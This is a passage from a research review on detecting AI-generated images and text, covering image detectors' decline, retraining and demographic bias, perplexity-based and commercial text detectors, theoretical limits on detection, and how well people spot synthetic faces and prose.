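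Chrysidis and colleagues tested detection on all 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they had classified as AI-generated, plus an equal number of authentic images from posts with false captions, matched by year. Three of the six systems were specialised detectors: SPAI, RINE and BFree. The other three were vision-language models, general-purpose models that take both pictures and text, and they had to answer "AI" or "real" from the image alone. None received further training. The table covers the four systems for which Chrysidis and colleagues state figures for the first and last half-years.

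| System | Type | True positive rate, early 2023 | True positive rate, late 2025 | False positive rate, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | Detector | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| BFree | Detector | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Vision-language model | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Vision-language model | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

The other two systems also declined. GPT-5-mini had the best accuracy over the whole period (69.9%) and the lowest false positive rate (15.1%), but it detected only 55% of the synthetic images.

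False positive rates stayed within a narrow range throughout, which helps identify the cause. If real photographs had changed, for example because phones had begun to process them differently, the false positive rate would probably have changed too. It would also have fallen if every image's score had drifted downwards. Instead, the scores of synthetic images fell towards those of real ones, as expected if generated images were becoming more like photographs.

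RINE's accuracy, which fell from 74.2% to 54.0%, allows a rough calculation. If a half-year contains equal numbers of real and synthetic images,

false positive rate = true positive rate + 1 − 2 × accuracy

This gives about 26% for early 2023 and 31% for late 2025. These figures are approximate because Chrysidis and colleagues balanced the numbers by year, not by half-year. RINE went from flagging synthetic images nearly three times as often as real ones to flagging them about 1.3 times as often. An operator might not notice this decline, because the people most likely to complain are those whose real photographs are flagged, and the share of real photographs flagged hardly changed.

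The vision-language models' early scores may be too high, which could also help explain their decline. These models are trained on huge collections of web pages, which could include some of the older test images. They also seem to rely partly on what a picture shows. All three correctly rejected a clean-looking image of the pope with a rainbow flag that the specialised detectors had passed. A forger can avoid that kind of detection by choosing a more ordinary scene.

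#### How far to trust the labels

The labels in CONVEX came from keywords in the notes and from Gemma 3, which was given the post, the note and the image. When the two labels disagreed, Gemma 3 labeled the image again with the keyword label as an added input, and the majority of the three labels was used. No expert examined each image. Gemma 3 was also one of the systems tested, which may have raised its score, although in the test it was given only the image.

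Chrysidis and colleagues checked a sample of image labels by hand and agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels and 92% of the "miscaptioned" ones. A constant share of wrong labels would lower the scores in every period alike, so wrong labels could create the appearance of a decline only if they became much more common. If RINE had lost none of its ability and flagged mislabelled photographs about 30% of the time, roughly four in five of the "AI-generated" labels in late 2025 would have to be wrong to produce its true positive rate of 39%.

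Selection is a more serious limit. An image enters the collection only if somebody suspects a problem and writes a note, so synthetic images that fooled everybody are missing, and the detectors might do worse on those. Raters also agreed on whether a note was helpful for only about 30% of the posts with AI-generated images. Some contributors cite an AI model's verdict as evidence, most often Grok's, which could favour Grok in the test. The authentic half is biased too, because it consists of photographs that people had used to mislead, many of them presumably old news pictures. The false positive rate for family photographs could be quite different.

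These limits make the exact percentages doubtful for X as a whole, but they do not obviously explain a decline that appears in all six systems.

### Retraining to keep pace

If detectors fail because their training data is old, the natural response is to keep supplying new data. Miyachi and Uys describe a system that does this through continuous competition. Both work for BitMind, which sells the resulting detector. The competition runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for useful computing work. Some participants run generators and earn more when their output fools the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and whoever submits the best one in each round gets the whole reward. BitMind then trains the winning design further and releases a dated snapshot.

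Miyachi and Uys ran successive snapshots on fixed sets of real media and media from recent generators. The table shows the AUC.

| Snapshot | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| 15 April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The November snapshot's training data included no output from these generators. The later snapshots had trained on other output from the same generator families, so the improvement measures how quickly the system catches up and doesn't show that it can detect output from generators it hasn't been trained on. The snapshots may also differ in design, and Miyachi and Uys have not yet retrained one design with and without the newest data to separate the effect of the design from that of the data.

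In a second test, the April snapshots classified media that participants generated in late June and early July, more than two months after training ended. They flagged 92.3% of 16,068 images and 80.0% of 17,039 videos, with little change from week to week. That is a good result for new material, but the test covered only three weeks and included no authentic media, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

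The false positive rates come from other tests. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, the April detector caught 58% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of the real clips. When its threshold was set to flag only 1% of real media, it caught 58% of the fake images in that collection and 24% of the fake videos. If fakes are rare, few moderators could tolerate a false positive rate much above 1%.

The detector's main failure on Community Forensics suggests that it still depends partly on traces of enlargement. Most current image generators work on a small compressed code, which a decoder then enlarges, or upsamples, into a picture. The detector had an AUC of at least 0.999 on every generator of this type in the test, but 0.856 on Hourglass, which produces pixels directly. Miyachi and Uys think it may have learned to recognise the decoder's upsampling, much as earlier detectors recognised the grid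 in GAN images, though they note that it detected Imagen 3's images well, and that model's predecessors also worked in pixels.

When a sign of AI generation stops working, developers can retrain a detector to find a new one. The new sign still depends on something generators can't yet do well, and developers have to obtain examples from a new generator before the detector can learn what that generator gets wrong.

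### What retraining can damage

A network trained only on the newest fakes tends to get worse at detecting older ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Time to Fake It* (Das, Böse and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on 11 collections of fake faces in order of publication. Without protection against forgetting, average accuracy on the collections seen so far had dropped to 46.6% by the fifth. Retraining on all the accumulated data at each step kept it near 99%.

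Storing everything is expensive and raises privacy concerns, so researchers have developed continual-learning methods that need less stored data. Das and colleagues tried six. Some replay a small sample of old images during training. Others limit changes to the parts of the network that mattered most for earlier data. Still others learn a separate set of small adjustments for each generator and choose among them when a new image arrives.

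They then compared errors across groups defined by age, gender and skin tone. Training used only the labels "real" and "fake", but the images also had demographic annotations for testing. One measure compares overall accuracy between groups, where 0 means equal accuracy and values nearer 1 mean a wider disparity. For skin tone, the disparity on the first collection was 0.070 when training on that collection ended. The table shows the disparity on the same collection after training on all 11, for four of the approaches.

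| Approach | Average accuracy on all 11 collections | Skin-tone disparity on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on everything | About 99% | 0.062 |
| SOYO (separate adjustments) | About 93% | 0.547 |
| DER++ (replayed sample) | About 88% | 0.288 |
| GradMatch (replayed sample) | About 88% | 0.231 |

SOYO came closest to full retraining in average accuracy, so an operator who checked only the average would have chosen it over the other two continual-learning methods. But it also had the widest disparity of all the detectors, above the 0.414 of the one with no protection against forgetting.

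Most measures worsened under all six methods, though some improved on some collections, and SOYO's disparities between men and women remained very small. Das and colleagues found that a shortage of training images from some groups was only part of the cause. SOYO, for instance, matched darker-skinned faces to the right set of adjustments less than half the time. It did better with lighter-skinned faces, although they were scarcer in the data.

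These results count more against retraining without all the old data than against retraining itself. When all the old data was available, most disparities changed little, and several shrank. Miyachi and Uys do not report BitMind's errors by demographic group, so it is unclear which pattern their system follows. In Das and colleagues' experiment, even the detector that had all the earlier data often failed on the next generator until it had trained on that generator's images.

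## Detectors for written text and the proof of their limits, 2019 to 2026

A generated photograph may contain a grid pattern that no camera produces. Text has no equivalent, because language models use the same words as people. A detector can only go by which words appear, how often and in what order. Developers have either trained a classifier on labelled samples of human and AI writing, as with images, or measured how predictable a text is to a language model. The second approach needs labelled samples only to set a threshold.

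### Predictability

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Software can therefore run a model over a finished text and record how probable each of the writer's words was. Perplexity summarises the result for a text of n words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of ln p(word, given the words before it))

If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Predictable text has low perplexity.

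*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) introduced a tool that shows such measurements to a human reader. For each word, it gives the probability, the rank in the model's list of predictions, and the entropy, or how uncertain the model was at that point. Generators at the time picked most of their words from near the top of the list, while people went further down it more often. According to *DeepTrust* (2022), GLTR raised readers' detection rate by 18 percentage points, but it worked less well on text from models unlike the ones it used for scoring. Gehrmann and colleagues knew that a generator could be made to choose unlikely words. They relied on a capability gap, expecting the result to be less coherent and so less likely to fool a reader.

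Some human writing is predictable simply because its subject is. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing each passage with near-copies of itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), which introduced a quicker version, describes the original method in three steps. One model makes slight rewrites of the passage, a second model works out the probability of the passage and of each rewrite, and the program compares them:

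score = ln p(passage) − average of ln p(rewrite)

DetectGPT scores a text by how much small changes to its wording lower the probability that a language model assigns to it. A model tends to generate wording to which it assigns a high probability, so almost any small change lowers that probability and the score is clearly positive. A person's wording has no such relation to the model, so the score is closer to zero. On machine-written news articles, DetectGPT's AUC was more than 0.1 higher than that of the best earlier test of this kind. But it used the probabilities of the model that had written the text, which an outside checker often can't obtain.

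These tests have become less effective. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tried Fast-DetectGPT, a related test called Binoculars and two older trained detectors on scientific abstracts that 23 language models had rewritten. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, all four missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites.

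### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI released a trained classifier on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. It was a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that on a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of the human writing. At those rates, if one text in ten came from an AI, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

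OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. It also pointed out that nobody can tell whether a person or an AI wrote a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, since there is only one correct answer. The company said at launch that it was unclear whether detection had a long-term advantage. It withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

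### Essays by non-native writers

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven widely used detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. On 88 essays by American eighth-graders, the detectors wrongly flagged about 5% on average.

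The two groups of essays differ in more than the writers' first language, but a further experiment suggests that vocabulary was the main cause of the gap in flag rates. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the word choices in the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to 12%. When they had it simplify the word choices in the American essays, the share flagged rose to 57%. The detectors treated low perplexity as evidence of AI, but people with a small English vocabulary also write low-perplexity text.

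The sample was small, and most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes a study with the opposite result. Its detectors, built specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays, separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. Schnell argues that the two results are compatible because a detector's error rate depends on whose writing it is tested on. A low average error rate can still hide a high rate for one group. For instance, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that on web pages from before 2022, an open model from the detection company Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages, while Binoculars flagged 2.8%.

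### The limit argument

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that even the best possible detector would become unreliable as language models improved, whereas these failures might only show that the detectors were poor.

Their argument uses the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI writing. Some share of human texts and some share of AI texts will pass any yes-or-no test, such as whether the text contains the word "delve". TV is the largest difference between those two shares that any test could achieve. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and 1 if no text could come from both.

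A detector with a threshold is itself a yes-or-no test, so its true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The AUC (usually AUROC in this literature) is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR. Putting in the highest TPR allowed at each point, with a ceiling of 1, gives

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The table shows how the limits depend on TV.

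| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most AI text a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column is the one that matters when accusing someone of using AI. A detector can catch 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones only if the TV is at least 0.89.

The mathematics is sound, but the argument's weak point is Sadasivan and colleagues' stated assumption that more advanced models bring TV down. They tested this by comparing the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text that GPT-2 had learned to imitate. There are far too many possible texts to compare directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The measured TV fell as the models got bigger. But sorting words into groups hides differences within each group, so the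 true TV is at least as large as the measured TV and could have stayed close to 1 for all four models. They acknowledge that the true TV is extremely hard to estimate.

The researchers had stronger evidence that an attacker can defeat particular detectors. When they put AI-written news articles through a paraphrasing program several times, the AUC of predictability tests fell from 0.965 to 0.252, so these tests typically rated the paraphrased AI articles as more human than the human ones. An older OpenAI classifier, set to a 1% false positive rate, caught 100% of the articles before paraphrasing and 60% after. Human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well.

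### The reply: collect more text

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but pointed out that it applies to a single sample. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts.

Suppose 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts contain a certain kind of phrase, and the posts don't differ in any other way. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.2. Flagging every post that has the phrase catches 60% of AI posts and wrongly flags 40% of human ones. Flagging an account when more than half of 25 independent posts contain the phrase catches about 85% of AI accounts and wrongly flags about 15% of human ones. With 101 posts, the figures are about 98% and 2%.

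In general, the total variation distance between sets of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, provided the original distance isn't exactly zero. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed for a given AUC on the order of

n ≈ (1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − AUC))

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two samples instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores for human and AI text followed bell curves of equal width, adding two independent scores would raise the AUC to only about 0.81, so something else probably contributed to the gain.

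The proof assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same source. Posts by one account about the same event resemble each other whoever wrote them, and Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem shows that detection takes more samples when they depend on each other. An account's owner may also write some posts and generate others. The reply works best for a busy account run entirely by a machine. It helps a teacher with one essay much less, because the essay's sentences all share a topic and an author.

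A longer essay still contains more evidence than a short one. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested three predictability methods on passages of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and none caught 80% of AI text at any of those lengths. It estimated that the simplest method would need about 1,100 tokens, or roughly 800 English words, to reach 80%. Thresholds also don't carry over between lengths. A Binoculars threshold set to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens flagged 29% of them at 10 tokens. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), all the detectors tested got worse when student essays were shortened from about 300 words to 50.

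Several texts from one person help only if the checker combines the evidence before deciding. If a university rejects an applicant when any one essay is flagged, each additional essay raises the risk of rejecting an honest applicant. At a false positive rate of 1% per essay, an honest applicant with five essays would have up to about a 5% chance of being flagged. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirmed on essays from before ChatGPT that false positive rates are higher per applicant than per essay, although the rates per essay were very low.

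### Has the distance shrunk?

Nobody can measure TV directly for whole texts, but a good detector sets a minimum for it. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts and flags almost no human ones, TV must be at least about 0.97 for that mixture of texts. Recent audits of commercial detectors are therefore evidence about the limit argument as well as about the products.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, audited three commercial detectors (GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram) and an open-source one on texts that included news, novels, résumés and reviews. The Decoder reports that Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. On short passages its error rates were mostly below 1%, though it missed 2% of restaurant reviews written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of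 longer human texts. All three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where the work was done. The open-source detector did far worse, misclassifying up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's research brief on the audit, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, written by 99 authors before 2022. Three leading AI models then wrote passages from two kinds of prompt. One was a basic request, such as for a short story about a lost dog. The other included five passages by a real author and asked the model to imitate their style.

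| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Missed, basic prompt | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Missed, imitated style | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| – by Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| – by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| – by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 14% | 14% |

Even with no false flags among 495 passages, the true false-flag rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each author contributed five passages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 texts by newer models. However, the human texts came from a public benchmark that the companies may have used in development.

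For ordinary prompts, then, TV was still close to 1 in mid-2026. The likely reason is that GPT-2 learned only to imitate web text, while later models also pick up habits from training on people's judgements of their answers, and developers have had little reason to remove them all.

AI-generated text is harder to detect when the model is asked to imitate human writing. In Epoch AI's tests, scientific writing was the hardest kind for all three detectors, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientists. Epoch AI didn't test paraphrasing tools or manual editing, which might hide more AI text.

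Newer AI models have also become better at detecting AI-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 general-purpose language models, none specially trained for the task, whether a person or an AI had written a text. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy was 55% for GPT-4o from 2024, 75% for GPT-5.2 from 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written documents in English, Pangram flagged none as AI-written and Gemini flagged one.

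One of Desai's co-authors works at Pangram. The human documents exclude text in other languages and web pages of doubtful origin. Familiarity with the benchmarks doesn't seem to explain the scores, since accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on stories from after the models' training ended.

### What a new model does to a detector

A detector can fail badly while human and AI writing still differ greatly, as Nakajima and Mizuno show most clearly. They took 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal, published between 2009 and 2018, and had each of 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce them to key points and write them out again. The researchers then trained detectors on the rewrites, adding models in order of release, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts.

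Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually worked on its next one. They caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors. But they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in 2026. The table shows how well different approaches detected Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

| Detector | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught | Human abstracts flagged |
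|---|---|---|
| Trained on Meta's earlier models | 3.8% | About 1% |
| Trained on Muse-Glimmer | 97.4% | About 1% |
| One detector trained on all 23 models | 66% | 0.8% |
| 23 detectors, flagging if any one does | 98.6% | 11.9% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 20% | 0.02% |

The second row shows that Muse-Glimmer does not write like a person. Its rewrites differ enough from human abstracts that a small, inexpensive detector catches nearly all of them after training on examples. The other detectors had learned to recognize text from different models.

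Pangram's results varied from model to model with no clear trend over time. It missed only 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5, the model that had defeated detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models. A screening office therefore can't judge a detector by its age, because a detector may lose very little accuracy over a year and then lose nearly all of it with one model release. Pangram has since replaced the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, and the newer version may do better on Muse-Glimmer.

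Retraining a detector only on the latest model makes it miss text from older ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, much as the image detectors stopped recognizing older fakes.

### Text with two authors

The theory assumes that a text is written either by a human or by an AI, but many people now have an AI polish their own drafts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that an AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts and GPTZero 38%, though neither had flagged any of the originals. For edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% and GPTZero 49%.

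Those flags are correct if the institution bans authors from using AI at all, but they are false accusations if it lets authors use AI to correct their English. Benchmarks and detectors also set different thresholds for editing. One benchmark that Desai and colleagues used counts a text as AI prose even after an edit that changed about 2% of the words, whereas Pangram labels text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. In the admissions study, counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use raised false positive rates, much more for Pangram than for GPTZero.

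### Readers who use AI a lot

People who often use AI for writing can spot AI-written text as well as the best detectors. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave hired readers sets of 60 articles, half written by people and half by AI. Four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing did little better than chance, catching 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging about half of the human ones, but they were quite confident in their answers.

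Five frequent users went on to judge 300 articles in total, without training or being told which answers were right. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. It stayed accurate when the researchers paraphrased the AI articles, and even when a model followed a guide to avoiding the clues these readers had said they used.

Individual readers were less reliable than the vote. One caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, and none of the articles written to avoid the readers' clues. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Another reader, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the test with Claude. A majority vote corrects such errors only if the readers rely on different clues. The test covered only English non-fiction of under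 1,000 words, and having five paid readers check each article is too slow and expensive for most screening.

### Favoured words and phrases

The readers' most common clue was vocabulary, which they mentioned in 53% of their explanations. Next was sentence structure, at 36%, with examples such as lists of exactly three items and the pattern "not only … but also". They also noticed invented quotations in which every speaker sounded the same.

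Some of these signs disappeared within a single generation of models. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the newer o1-pro tended to use the names of real people. Readers in Russell and colleagues' study thought that AI text avoided dashes, so they treated a dash as a sign of a human writer. The em dash later became a sign of AI, until Claude Opus 5.5 almost stopped using it.

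Other patterns have lasted longer. One reader in the 2025 study complained of sentences like "it's not just this, it's this". Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) still listed "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and frequent use of the word "quietly" as examples of what outside detectors look for. Those detectors rely on such patterns because they don't have the key to Claude's watermark.

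Each model has tells, but the individual tells change between models. Graphite's counts fit this, since Opus 5.5 had nearly as many favoured words and patterns as Opus 5 even without the em dash. Nakajima and Mizuno compared word frequencies in different models' rewrites and found that the more two models differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. A detector that used only word frequencies, with no neural network, failed at the same points.

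A list of suspicious words is likely to go out of date when a new model comes out. Developers could also train a model to match the word frequencies of human writing, so a model's overuse of certain words is a capability gap, or perhaps something developers have not tried to fix.

Changes in human writing can also affect the tells. When the frequent AI users in Russell and colleagues' study wrongly flagged a human article, it was often because its author had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw said that detectors had flagged a sample she wrote herself, and that she had since changed her style. The phrases that models use often become better evidence of AI if many writers avoid them, and worse evidence if writers pick them up from the models.

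## Hands, lettering and what people can still see, from 2022

When text-to-image generators reached the public in 2022, malformed hands and garbled lettering became the best-known signs of an AI-generated picture. Spotting the wrong number of fingers takes no practice, unlike noticing that a text overuses a phrase.

### Why hands went wrong

Hands take up little of most pictures. If a standing person is 1,024 pixels tall in a picture, a hand is roughly 110 pixels long and a finger about 10 pixels wide. Stable Diffusion and similar models generate a compressed version of the picture that is eight times smaller in each direction, where that finger is barely more than one cell wide. Training averages the error over the whole picture, so an extra finger adds very little to the error, although a viewer may notice the finger at once.

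Hands also change shape far more than faces do. Fingers bend, overlap, disappear behind cups and interlock with the fingers of another hand. A photograph may show only two fingers of a hand, or ten fingers clumped together, so flat pictures don't consistently show that a hand has five. A model that learns from them only that a finger usually has another beside it may draw more than five. Guo and colleagues likewise attribute malformed teeth to the difficulty of drawing several similar structures side by side.

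This account of hands is plausible, but it is hard to say how much each cause contributed, because larger models, sharper pictures and better training data tend to arrive together.

### Why lettering went wrong

The cause of garbled lettering is better established. A generator's text encoder, the component that turns the user's prompt into numbers, first splits the prompt into tokens. A common word such as "bakery" may be a single token, and then the encoder receives one identifying number and none of the letters. It can learn from its training text that bakeries sell bread, but it can learn the spelling only indirectly. The image network then has to draw six letters in the right order from numbers that mostly describe meaning. The result often looked like lettering from a distance but made no sense up close.

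Liu, Garrette and colleagues tested this explanation in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022). They compared encoders that receive individual characters with encoders that receive only tokens. Image models with character-level encoders spelled words better, especially rare ones. A model may see a common word on enough signs and book covers to learn what it looks like, but has few chances to learn a rare one.

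### When the repairs came

Hands improved first. Midjourney's version 5, released in March 2023, drew them much better than version 4. Stability AI advertised better spelling when it announced Stable Diffusion 3 in February 2024, and OpenAI promoted accurate lettering in the image generator it added to GPT-4o in March 2025. In *Can You Spot an AI Generated Image?* (2026), the educator Leon Furze, who runs an online "Real or Fake" game, dates noticeable improvement across the major models to late 2024. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* said that distorted fingers and other obvious flaws had largely disappeared by July 2026.

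A badly drawn hand is still good evidence that a picture is synthetic, since older generators remain in use and few photographs show a sixth finger. But a normal hand is no longer useful evidence that a picture is real. Suppose half of a set of pictures are synthetic, 30% of the synthetic ones have a visibly wrong hand, and none of the real ones do. A picture with normal hands then has a 41% chance of being synthetic. If only 1% of the synthetic pictures have a wrong hand, that chance is 49.7%, almost the same as the 50% chance before the viewer checked the hands.

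### Shadows, reflections and perspective

Forensic analysts had reason to expect errors of geometry to last longer. A camera maps a point at position (X, Y, Z), where Z is its distance in front of the lens, to the image position (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the focal length. Follow a straight line in the direction (a, b, c) away from the camera, and its image approaches the point

(fa/c, fb/c)

This vanishing point depends only on the line's direction, so parallel lines in the scene converge at the same point in the picture. An analyst can extend the edges of floor tiles or window frames and check whether they meet where they should.

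Reflections in a flat mirror allow a similar test. The line from any object to its reflection is perpendicular to the mirror, so all such lines are parallel and share a vanishing point. For shadows, the analyst draws a line from a point on the shadow through the point on the object that cast it. The line must pass through the light source's position in the picture, or where it would be if the picture extended far enough. If the only light source is one lamp or the sun, all the lines must meet at one point, even if the ground is uneven.

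A generator can make each shadow look convincing and still fail this test, because the test compares distant parts of the picture. In 2022, Hany Farid, a specialist in photo forensics, gave two reasons for examining the perspective of DALL-E 2's pictures: the program had no explicit model of geometry, and people often overlook even glaring geometric errors. The second reason affects how long the tell lasts, because if users don't notice bad shadows, their complaints and ratings give developers little reason to fix them.

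*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, a Microsoft study based on a large online quiz, fits Farid's view of human perception. It found that people did best on portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. Streets are full of parallel edges and cast shadows, so if the generators were getting these wrong, the players made little use of those errors.

The recent counts by Guo and colleagues cover only portraits. Their annotators looked for illogical light sources and missing shadows, and found such faults in at most 20% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from GRAM-HD, a GAN published in 2023. They found none in 100 images from GPT-5, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. They also found none in the images from the two older StyleGAN models, so a lack of lighting faults doesn't show that an image came from a newer generator.

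A portrait with a blurred background contains few shadows to compare, and the annotators judged by eye without drawing lines. The counts are therefore weak evidence of whether a street scene generated by GPT-5 would pass a geometric test. Each annotator also labelled images from only one generator, so some differences between generators may come from the annotators, although a co-author reviewed all the labels.

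Even if current generators fail the geometry test, the failure is a capability gap that developers could close. The rules of geometry are public, and a developer could train a model on computer-rendered scenes that obey them exactly. A forger could also build the scene in ordinary 3D software and use the generator only for surface detail.

### How often people are right

In a 2022 study widely cited as a baseline, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed people faces one at a time, some photographed and some generated by StyleGAN2, and asked whether each was real. Untrained participants were right 48% of the time. Another group, who learned about common flaws beforehand and received feedback after each answer, reached 59%.

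Later tests used a wider range of pictures. The Microsoft quiz collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) used harder material, a set of 120 real photographs and carefully selected Midjourney pictures. The 165 participants averaged 54% over 233 sessions of 20 images each, and those who played again improved little. Participants took an average of 7.3 seconds per image, probably longer than most people spend on a picture in a social media feed.

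The best evidence of a change over time comes from Luke Emberson and Amreeta Das, who published their results in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 3 December 2026. US adults recognised about 71% of pictures from early Midjourney models as AI-generated, compared with 54% of pictures from models released since 2025. These are worded as true positive rates, which depend partly on how suspicious people are. But general suspicion can't easily explain the gap between old and new models, because people have presumably grown more suspicious of pictures since 2022.

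By contrast, Guo and colleagues' participants found portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 easier to recognise than those from StyleGAN2. The two findings can both be true. The newer portraits in that study came straight from the generator and often looked idealised, while the harder Midjourney set had been carefully selected, which a forger can also do.

At 54% accuracy, human judgement is almost useless for finding rare fakes. If people are right 54% of the time about both real and synthetic pictures, and 1% of pictures are synthetic, only about 1.2% of the pictures they call fake will be fake.

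### Faces that look more real than photographs

People do worse than guessing on some AI-generated faces, judging them to be real more often than actual photographs. To study why, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, used an older psychological theory that treats every face as a point in an imaginary space, with the average face at the centre. Unusual faces lie further out and are easier to remember. Faces near the centre seem familiar, and people apparently mistake this familiarity for a sign that the face is real.

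A study of 125 people by UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University (ANU) supports this account. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) says the participants included 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces* reports that computer models placed the AI faces much closer to the centre of the space than the real ones. Ordinary participants were right 50.7% of the time and super-recognisers 57.3%.

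In November 2026, the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* described a study led by the psychologist Natalie Ebner. Her team showed 80 faces, half of them AI-generated, to 126 people aged 18 to 89 while scanning their brains. Younger and older adults both rated the AI faces as more real than the photographs, with a stronger effect among older adults. The anterior insula, a region that helps people notice possible reasons for caution, was less active when they viewed the AI faces. The weaker its response, the more real people thought the AI faces were.

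The scans don't explain the age difference, because activity in the insula did not differ significantly between the groups. A correlation also can't show whether weaker insula activity made people trust the faces or merely accompanied that trust.

An excess of average faces is itself a tell. A generator that had reached the optimum described by Goodfellow and colleagues would produce unusual faces as often as they occur in its training photographs. But averageness is partly a matter of settings. StyleGAN models turn random noise into a code w for each face, and users commonly move that code towards the average code w̄ to avoid malformed results:

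w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

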